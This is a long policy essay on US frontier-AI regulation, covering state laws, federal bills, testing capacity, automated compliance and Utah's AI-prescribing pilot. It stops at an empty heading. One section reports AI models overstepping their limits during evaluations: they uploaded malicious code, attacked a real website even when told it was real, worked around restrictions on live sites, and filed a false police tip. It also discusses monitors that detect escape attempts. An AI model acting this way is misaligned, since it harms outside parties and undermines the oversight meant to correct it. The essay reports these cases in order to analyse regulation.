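The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws and has asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. A second order, in June 2026, set up voluntary testing of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory.

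In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre has also lost staff. The government hired a director in April and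 fired that person within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since the summer, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The centre has already stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

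Congress has yet to decide how large the centre should be. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for it. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right figures.

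### The case for restraint

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the best-known case for leaving developers alone. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sacks answered that the companies were free to do so, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks objected to the accompanying requests for a suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks thinks that liability and market pressure already discipline developers. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that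 fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The cartel objection is serious because rivals that agree to slow down can also protect their lead and their prices, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from collusion. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others. The two companies in Laufer and colleagues' model had a similar problem, since neither would invest fully in safety until the law required both to. A law that bound every frontier developer would remove the need for an agreement, so the objection counts more against an antitrust waiver than against regulation.

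The testing centre's small size strengthens the case for restraint. If a body with $10 million a year had to approve every frontier model, it would either hold up useful products for months or pass them after a superficial look, which might give the public false confidence. The power to block models could also be abused. Although Karen Kornbluh favours strict rules, she notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Congress would therefore find it hard to protect a new regulator from a White House that wanted to punish one company or help another.

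Such abuse can happen without a statute, however. LawAI points out that the government can already use legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI, and that these give an affected company no due process. A developer that fears arbitrary interference might prefer a law with clear limits to no law.

Competition with China is the administration's other main concern. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. He has also proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, and each wait delayed American progress by its full length, the whole lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, which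 Kornbluh reports they have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips, but these would slow Chinese developers only to the extent that officials could limit smuggling.

Businesses also object to obeying different rules in different states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the state laws. This is an efficiency argument for a single set of rules, whether strict or lenient.

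### The charge of regulatory capture

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Amodei published a more detailed plan for legislation on 30 November and that Sacks called it regulatory capture. Amodei had already mentioned that accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for a slowdown. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes an unregulated race between AI companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes, but says that Anthropic is winning that race and should not decide how the industry slows down.

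A leading company can gain from regulation if the rules burden small rivals most, if compliance protects it from lawsuits, or if a weak national law replaces stricter state ones. On these points the November plan looks less like capture than Sacks suggests. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. His position on liability also answers Sacks's complaint that an approval process would replace product liability.

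But the plan could still suit Anthropic, because blocking the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities could keep a close rival from overtaking it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest investors expected the plan to hurt the company much.

The charge of capture fits an earlier Anthropic proposal better. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, so the government would have had less control over whether they were competent and independent. Officials could have blocked a model only by showing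 a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A month before the leak, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal law, in a letter that the advocacy group ARI (2026) published. The coalition wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The leaked draft conflicted with the demand on state rules, and unlicensed evaluators would have only weakly met the demand for independent audits. The draft's standard of proof was a bigger problem, because officials would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and they lack the ability to detect danger that this would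 require.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report.

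These laws need few technical staff, but they reveal only what developers notice and disclose. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report. The law mostly defines incidents as deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, which leaves out many early warnings. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer that expects disclosure to cost more has no financial reason to report, even if the state is certain to find out. In June Anthropic proposed federal penalties tied to worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

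Some states may go further. Kornbluh describes an expert report, commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that proposes having state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. Developers would have to prove that they could shut a model down, and the state could order them to do so. In July the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House's version of the bill has no such requirement. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the requirement will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027.

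Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. But a draft federal bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it took effect before any state had tried compulsory independent testing, Congress would lose a chance to learn whether such testing works.

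### How the new proposals would find dangerous models

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules than the laws in force. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are drafting the SAFE AI Act and published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. In his November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes slowing development but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The table compares these proposals with Anthropic's leaked draft and the report to Newsom.

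| Proposal | How officials would learn of a danger | What could follow | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports, and tests by evaluators whom the government assigns | Civil penalties, or an emergency order to stop a model | A supply of independent evaluators |
| Kelly's framework | Federal examiners working inside the companies | Stronger safeguards for higher hazard levels, and liability for hiding serious risks | An agreed hazard scale and expert examiners |
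| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies | A block on training or release, and a 60- to 90-day wait | A way to measure how much stronger a new model is |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a licence | A block, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Evidence strong enough for a court |
| Report to Newsom | Licensed auditors and proof that the off switch works | A state order to shut a model down | A licensing body and auditors |

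When models are tested matters as much as who tests them. A rule that applied only to finished products would not have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which happened during tests. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before broad use inside the company as well as before release. Amodei's plan would apply earlier, requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Both would cover the period before release, which the EU's law may not.

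Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would assign the evaluators, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The Gujarat reforms also included changes to the auditors' pay and rechecks of their work, so assignment alone may achieve less.

Kornbluh wants developers to prove that a model meets safety standards, as drug companies must for a new drug. When tests are poor, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that tests can expose only one of the five. If the government must prove danger, it blocks that one model and the other four are released. Now suppose that developers must prove safety, and that they succeed for 57 of the 95 safe models and, wrongly, for one of the dangerous ones. This rule blocks three more dangerous models than the first but also holds back 38 safe ones. It is worth adopting if releasing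 a dangerous model does more than about 13 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

Weaker tests strengthen the case for restraint here, because developers can prove safety for fewer models and the stricter rule blocks more useful products for each dangerous one it stops. If the potential harm is also growing, the rule may still easily stop enough dangerous products to justify blocking the useful ones. A legislator who wants to shift the burden of proof should therefore also fund better tests, which reduce both the number of useful products blocked and the number of dangerous ones released.

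### Deadlines and waiting periods

Agencies may take years to write the standards that this testing requires. Kelly's framework would give them six months to publish the hazard levels. Kornbluh suggests adding default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this in 1984 with a law that would ban companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time.

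A strict default of this kind gives a company that dislikes a rule a reason to help the agency finish. Under an ordinary deadline, the company benefits when the agency is late, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because its standards were not ready. However, the agency may rush out a poor standard to avoid the default. Legislators also have to write the default before they know what the experts will conclude, so it has to be simple enough for an ordinary inspector to apply.

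A waiting period gives evaluators time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, under which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it, though it may use the model for safety work. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began rapidly improving itself. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months.

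The extra time is useful only if evaluators can use it to find problems and somebody can act on what they find. The wait is also hard to enforce, because officials would have to know when training had finished, whether the new model was significantly more capable than the last, and whether any researcher had used it early. METR has found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, and only someone with access to a company's internal records could check for early use. Amodei's waiting period therefore depends on the evaluators that the same plan would place inside the companies.

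### The capacity that the bills assume

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a policy framework that OpenAI published. It argues that the framework reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, somebody has to define a dangerous capability before evaluators can test for it, and evaluators have to use similar tests before anyone can compare two companies' reports. Kelly's framework accounts for this by putting the hazard scale first, though six months is a short time for so many agencies to agree on one.

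The cost is small by federal standards. If the government placed ten examiners in each of five companies, at $300,000 a person, it would spend $15 million a year. That is more than the testing centre's entire budget but less than 1% of the $2.1 billion that Kornbluh says the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The examiners would also need computing and support staff, which the $100 million that Obernolte proposed would probably cover.

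Hiring qualified people would be harder. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic's stock market flotation left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each, which no civil service salary can match. The government could borrow specialists from its national laboratories, as Kelly proposes, or license outside auditors. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue companies that break federal rules, which would add lawyers without adding federal staff. But someone would still have to discover the violations, and most of the evidence would be inside the companies.

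### What Anthropic failed to notice

The argument for leaving safety to developers depends on developers knowing what their models do. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, warned investors in flotation documents quoted by Kornbluh that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and its record in 2026 supports the warning.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet before the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real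 company's website in four runs. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation.

This mistake does not fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

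A second set of incidents was less dramatic. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. During one evaluation in July, an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

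The company judged the overall impact minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. Because of the spam filter, the police had no reason to complain, so a liability system that waits for victims to come forward would never have dealt with the case. The model was not a frontier model with abilities that nobody understood. Anthropic controlled it and had the records, but still took about two months to find and report what had happened.

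Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has also built, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. These cases suggest that when models stay on a developer's computers, problems are harder to detect than to correct.

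### Would outsiders have done better?

One reading of these incidents is that outside oversight would fail too. If a company with complete access can miss a false police report for weeks, an examiner from an underfunded agency will probably miss it too. The four break-ins support this view because hiring independent testers had created the problem. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built.

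Random sampling is also unlikely to find such cases. If ten of the 481 million transcripts contained a serious incident, an auditor who read a random million of them, which no human team could do, would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten. An examiner therefore needs access to the developer's automated monitors as well as its records, and some way to check that the monitors work. For example, the examiner could plant invented incidents among the real records and count how many the monitors find. Like a backcheck, this would cover only the kinds of incident the examiner had thought of.

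Outsiders have a clearer advantage in disclosure than in detection. An outside examiner working inside the company has less reason than its managers to delay disclosure until a convenient moment, and could ensure that victims and officials hear of an incident as soon as anyone knows about it. Boeing's engineers asked the right questions about MCAS, but the FAA did not hear them. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. These evaluators may shorten such delays, but the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can change its terms.

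Some of these incidents also suggest a rule that requires much less detection. In the four break-ins, the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. An inspector can check a connection far more easily than a model's intentions. Kornbluh proposes that companies test dangerous models in sealed environments, as laboratories must with deadly pathogens. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment rules to a House bill. Such a requirement is close to the bright lines that Glaeser and Shleifer favour, and it could serve as the default while agencies work on a hazard scale. It would not have prevented every action in Anthropic's October report, because some happened during internal use, where employees may need a model that can reach the internet.

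## AI that does compliance and inspection work

The argument for less regulation depends on each rule preventing less harm per dollar as AI improves. But AI can also make rules cheaper to follow. Much of a firm's compliance cost comes from reading the law, running tests, keeping records and writing reports, and AI models can already do some of this work. If they come to do most of it, a rule that is too expensive today could become worth having.

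### A law that waits for cheap compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) turns this idea into a proposal for legislators. Cullen O'Keefe, of the research institute LawAI, is more worried about governments regulating AI too late, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier about them regulating it too soon. Their argument has five steps.

1. Compliance can be very expensive, especially for small firms. California put the initial cost of its privacy law at about $55 billion.
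2. Legislators usually limit the burden by exempting some firms, such as those whose models took less than a set amount of computation to train. This changes who pays but does not make compliance any cheaper.
3. AI agents can do a growing share of work at a computer. They can test another model for flaws, watch for incidents, keep track of changes in the law and draft reports to regulators.
4. As agents improve, the cost of meeting any given rule should therefore fall.
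5. A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI tools can do the required work cheaply and accurately. O'Keefe and Frazier call this condition an "automatability trigger".

Some compliance burdens would remain. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers where the law requires them, or shorten a fixed waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan.

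*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* includes a sample trigger for a hypothetical law against exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could review.

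The proposal supports lighter rules now and heavier ones later. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) describes it as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit to accepting regulation once AI has advanced further.

One problem is that the trigger depends on the cost of compliance, not on the danger. O'Keefe and Frazier expect that systems too weak to automate compliance will also be less risky, but AI abilities advance unevenly. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into AISI's hardest network, yet none of the leading models Epoch AI tested met Epoch's standard for office work. If a law on cyberattack skills could take effect only once a dependable compliance agent existed, it might still not be in force.

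The accuracy requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. There probably aren't 300 distinct models known to help novices make pathogens. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a tool that just meets the standard will also flag about ten harmless models for each dangerous one. The trigger would suit rules on hiring or lending better, because those fields have plenty of past cases to test a tool on.

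On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed who would build the tool. Rozenshtein, the host, suggested that AI companies have little reason to create something that brings a rule into force. O'Keefe replied that antitrust law would stop them from agreeing to hold it back, and that outsiders could build it on open-weight models. Rozenshtein also asked why governments should not set a date and let companies work out how to comply, as they have done with car emissions. Frazier was open to combining the two approaches, with the law taking effect when the tool arrived or after a fixed period such as three years.

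A fixed date would improve the proposal considerably, because companies that expected the rule to bind them anyway would want the tool to exist. The date would also limit the damage a reluctant official could do, since O'Keefe and Frazier concede that nothing in their sample text forces the commerce secretary to make the finding.

### Will compliance cost almost nothing?

The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), predicting that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that critics of regulation should stop objecting to it. He goes through the main duties in the EU's AI Act, including technical documentation, dataset summaries, instructions for users and staff training, and argues that AI can do all or part of each.

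The claim is narrow because Ohm counts only office work as a compliance burden. If a law bans facial recognition, a police force may have to dismantle an expensive system and find other ways to investigate crimes, but Ohm's definition excludes those costs. Ohm also accepts that AI cannot take over duties that require people to deal with one another, such as consulting the public, and warns that legislators may write needlessly complex laws once complexity seems to add no burden.

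O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also point out that even if compliance is forecast to become cheap, governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

Ohm argues that if AI is too unreliable to handle fairly routine compliance paperwork, it will cause harms that make regulation more necessary. This is only partly right. Unreliable AI may do more harm, but firms would also have to pay people to do the compliance work, so the inefficiency argument would still hold.

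Tests of how well AI does this work give mixed results. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 120 technical documents about fictional systems for purposes such as credit scoring and supervising exams. Three legal experts and ten language models rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with one article of the AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven documents. But o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of the documents and stricter on 2%. The experts did not always agree with each other, and gave one credit-scoring document scores of 1, 5 and 5.

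Today's models are more capable than these and would probably do better. The bigger limitation is that the test measured only whether a model could judge a description of a system. In a real assessment, somebody also has to check whether the description is true.

The tools firms can use now are much less impressive. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that tell firms how the Act applies to them. Ten covered the rules on which uses are prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the duties that depend on evidence from inside the firm, such as data governance and human oversight. One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer when the user objected. The researchers warn that such tools may give firms a false sense of compliance. However, ten of the 12 did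 not use AI, so the study is a poor guide to what a capable agent could do.

### What compliance costs now

A law that takes effect when compliance becomes cheap needs a good measure of compliance costs, and the existing estimates are poor. Marino and colleagues cite figures of up to two and a half days of work and €7,500 per system for assessments under the EU's AI Act, but these date from 2021, three years before the Act became law.

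*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official American compliance estimates with some produced by language models. California's economists consulted people in industry and concluded that a business would need 120 hours in the first year for the risk assessments in new privacy rules, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applies a similar method to an early version of the state's law on frontier models. The table gives the hours per firm in the first year.

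| Rule | Official estimate | Language models' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 730 |
| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI | 333 | 280 to 1,140 |
| New York, frontier models (June 2025 version) | None given | 1,070 to 2,810 |

Rinehart concludes that governments systematically underestimate the compliance burden. The models' estimates are weak evidence for this, because nobody has compared them with what firms spent, and for one rule the highest estimate is nine times the lowest. Where the models agree, it may be because they learned from similar text.

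The official figures are also unreliable. The federal estimate of 333 hours per company comes from dividing 5,000 hours by 15, the most companies the rule might cover. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart's ten-year totals appear to be wrong. California expected the risk assessments to cost businesses $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years that is less than $0.8 billion, but Rinehart puts it at $4 billion to $7 billion. The article's totals for the rules on automated decisions are too high by a similar factor.

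Even the highest estimate for New York is small for a frontier developer. If each of the 2,810 hours cost $148, the market rate that Rinehart gives for a cybersecurity consultant, the total would be about $416,000. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so compliance would add less than half a percent to that cost. Paperwork is therefore a weak reason to exempt frontier developers, and automating it would do little to change their views on rules that delay or block a product. Paperwork costs matter more to small firms. On the podcast, Frazier said that updating a privacy policy may cost a startup $5,000, when a typical startup spends about $55,000 a month.

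A legislature can also cut costs by rewriting the rule. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced many of the governance requirements in the state's AI law with notices to consumers and "meaningful human review", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. This reduced the burden on firms immediately, but it removed some of the paperwork that AI may soon do cheaply and relied more on human review, which by definition needs people.

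### When cheap reports are less informative

Suppose a rule makes employers report every year on how their hiring software treats applicants. Compliance costs them $100 million a year, and the reports help the regulator prevent $60 million of harm, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test. If AI cuts the cost of compliance by 90%, to $10 million, the rule passes easily. The table shows what happens if the reports then become less informative, in millions of dollars a year.

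| Situation | Harm prevented | Compliance cost | Cost of checking reports | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the reports | 60 | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| AI writes equally informative reports | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| AI writes much less informative reports | 8 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| The regulator also checks a sample | 50 | 10 | 12 | 28 |

With compliance this cheap, the reports could lose five-sixths of their value before the rule stopped being worthwhile. If AI can do only part of the work, a smaller loss would be enough. Suppose $30 million of the original cost was for changes to the software itself, which AI did not make cheaper. Compliance would still cost $37 million, and the rule would cost more than it was worth if its benefit dropped by more than about 38%.

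A detailed report used to be some evidence that somebody had examined the system, because it was hard to write one without doing so. An AI model can produce an equally detailed report whether or not anyone ran the tests, so reports could lose value.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that Delve called the accusations misleading and said they contained inaccuracies. If the allegations are true, customers who paid for quick certification may be breaking the law without knowing it.

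Rozenshtein raised a related worry on the podcast, that firms would learn to satisfy the automated test without becoming safer. Frazier answered that firms would have little reason to do this, because the proposal did not necessarily reward them for a good result. But the paper suggests such rewards. Firms that properly used an approved tool might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that they had complied. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to a firm that fed the tool misleading information, but a regulator that inspects firms less often is less likely to catch them doing this.

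Cheaper compliance helps a weak regulator because a smaller expected penalty is enough to make firms obey. This helps most when the rule requires something useful in itself, such as running a test, and least when it requires only a document.

### How agencies use AI

The best evidence that AI can help inspectors comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has worked with researchers since 2015 to predict which sites are breaking the rules. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* reports that machine learning increased detection of hazardous waste violations by 82%, and that the method then went into use nationwide. The researchers estimate that a newer model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect air pollution violations. They have proposed a randomised trial to test the model and find out whether inspectors follow its advice.

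An agency can use a gain like this to find more violations or to save money. If each inspection found 82% more violations, the agency could make 45% fewer visits and still find as many as before. Governments that are already cutting back may be tempted to take the savings. The workplace safety agency OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections between April and September 2025 than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026). With fewer visits, firms that the model rates as safe may conclude that they will never be inspected.

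The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses AI more widely but has shown fewer results so far. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports that more than 70% of its staff use Elsa, an assistant based on a language model. According to Fox Rothschild's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, the agency says that tasks that took reviewers two or three days now take six minutes. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. In July 2025 there were reports that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist, and the FDA's commissioner at the time acknowledged that it could make things up. A reviewer who has to check every citation loses some of the time saved.

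In April 2026 the FDA began using AI to choose low-risk facilities for one-day inspections, which are shorter than usual. It completed 46 that month, according to Medmarc's *FDA Unveils Upgrades for the Agency's Elsa AI Agent*. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* explains that inspectors can extend a visit if they find something worrying, and that the FDA intends the short visits to supplement full inspections.

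The number of visits does not show whether the AI chooses well. A facility with a good record may have a new problem that a one-day visit is too short to reveal. The FDA could measure how often this happens by fully inspecting a random sample of the facilities the AI rates as low-risk. An FDA official said in May that an inspection run entirely by AI was still theoretical, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). The agency is also testing whether AI can spot suspicious patterns in shrimp imports.

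These tools help an agency decide where to look, and people still judge what they find there. The EPA's success also depended on knowing what a violation looks like, and that knowledge is often missing for frontier models.

### Firms have AI too

Regulated firms can usually afford more and better AI than the agencies that regulate them. A frontier developer can use unreleased models and thousands of agents, while the US government's testing centre has $10 million a year for all its work. But the regulator doesn't need to match the firm's effort if it checks a random sample of the firm's claims, as with the backchecks in Gujarat.

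AI will also help firms find gaps in the rules. Jin, Sokol and Wagman's *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* analyses a firm that responds to a penalty by redesigning its harmful conduct, so that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are capped, the firm may comply from the start, stop once it is caught, or keep redesigning indefinitely. The paper shows that better monitoring with AI can move a firm from endless redesign to stopping when caught, but only under certain conditions. Even then, the firm does harm until the regulator notices, so a danger that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears would still need regulation in advance.

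Another risk is that firms and regulators will rely on the same few models. Suppose a firm's AI misses 10% of serious faults and the regulator's AI also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of serious faults get past both. But if they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes in both reviews, the second review catches nothing new and 10% get past. A lenient model such as o3 mini would be a particularly bad choice for both jobs.

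O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving companies that build compliance tools early access to restricted models, and a government could demand the same for its inspectors. This could close the gap in quality, but an inspector who uses a developer's best model to examine that developer's work may inherit the developer's blind spots. Using a rival company's model would help, as would having people repeat a random sample of the reviews, though both would reduce the savings.

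## Loosening oversight in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

The argument for less regulatory intervention usually starts from AI that regulators can't supervise. A separate argument is that some AI needs less supervision because it does its job well. Utah has been testing this second argument since January 2026 by letting a few companies' AI systems take over parts of prescribing medicines, under supervision that loosens as good results accumulate.

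Utah does this through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state relaxes a rule for one company in return for reports and audits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to learn whether the rule should change. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, by a year each time.

### How the acne pilot works

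In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that its AI would issue initial prescriptions for acne in Utah. Patients pay at least $4.99 a month, answer health questions and scan their faces from five angles. They receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. "Hard stops" block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Physicians' checks loosen in three stages.

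| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly review of samples, but the state and the company both describe monthly samples. The AI can advance to the next stage only if the state approves in writing and the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time, missed no hard stops and caused no serious adverse events. After a serious failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

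Physicians will do less checking as the pilot proceeds, but the company has duties that a dermatologist prescribing the same cream normally doesn't have. It must send the state monthly safety summaries and let outside firms examine its decision logs. It must also carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, and patients keep their right to sue.

### What the older pilot has found

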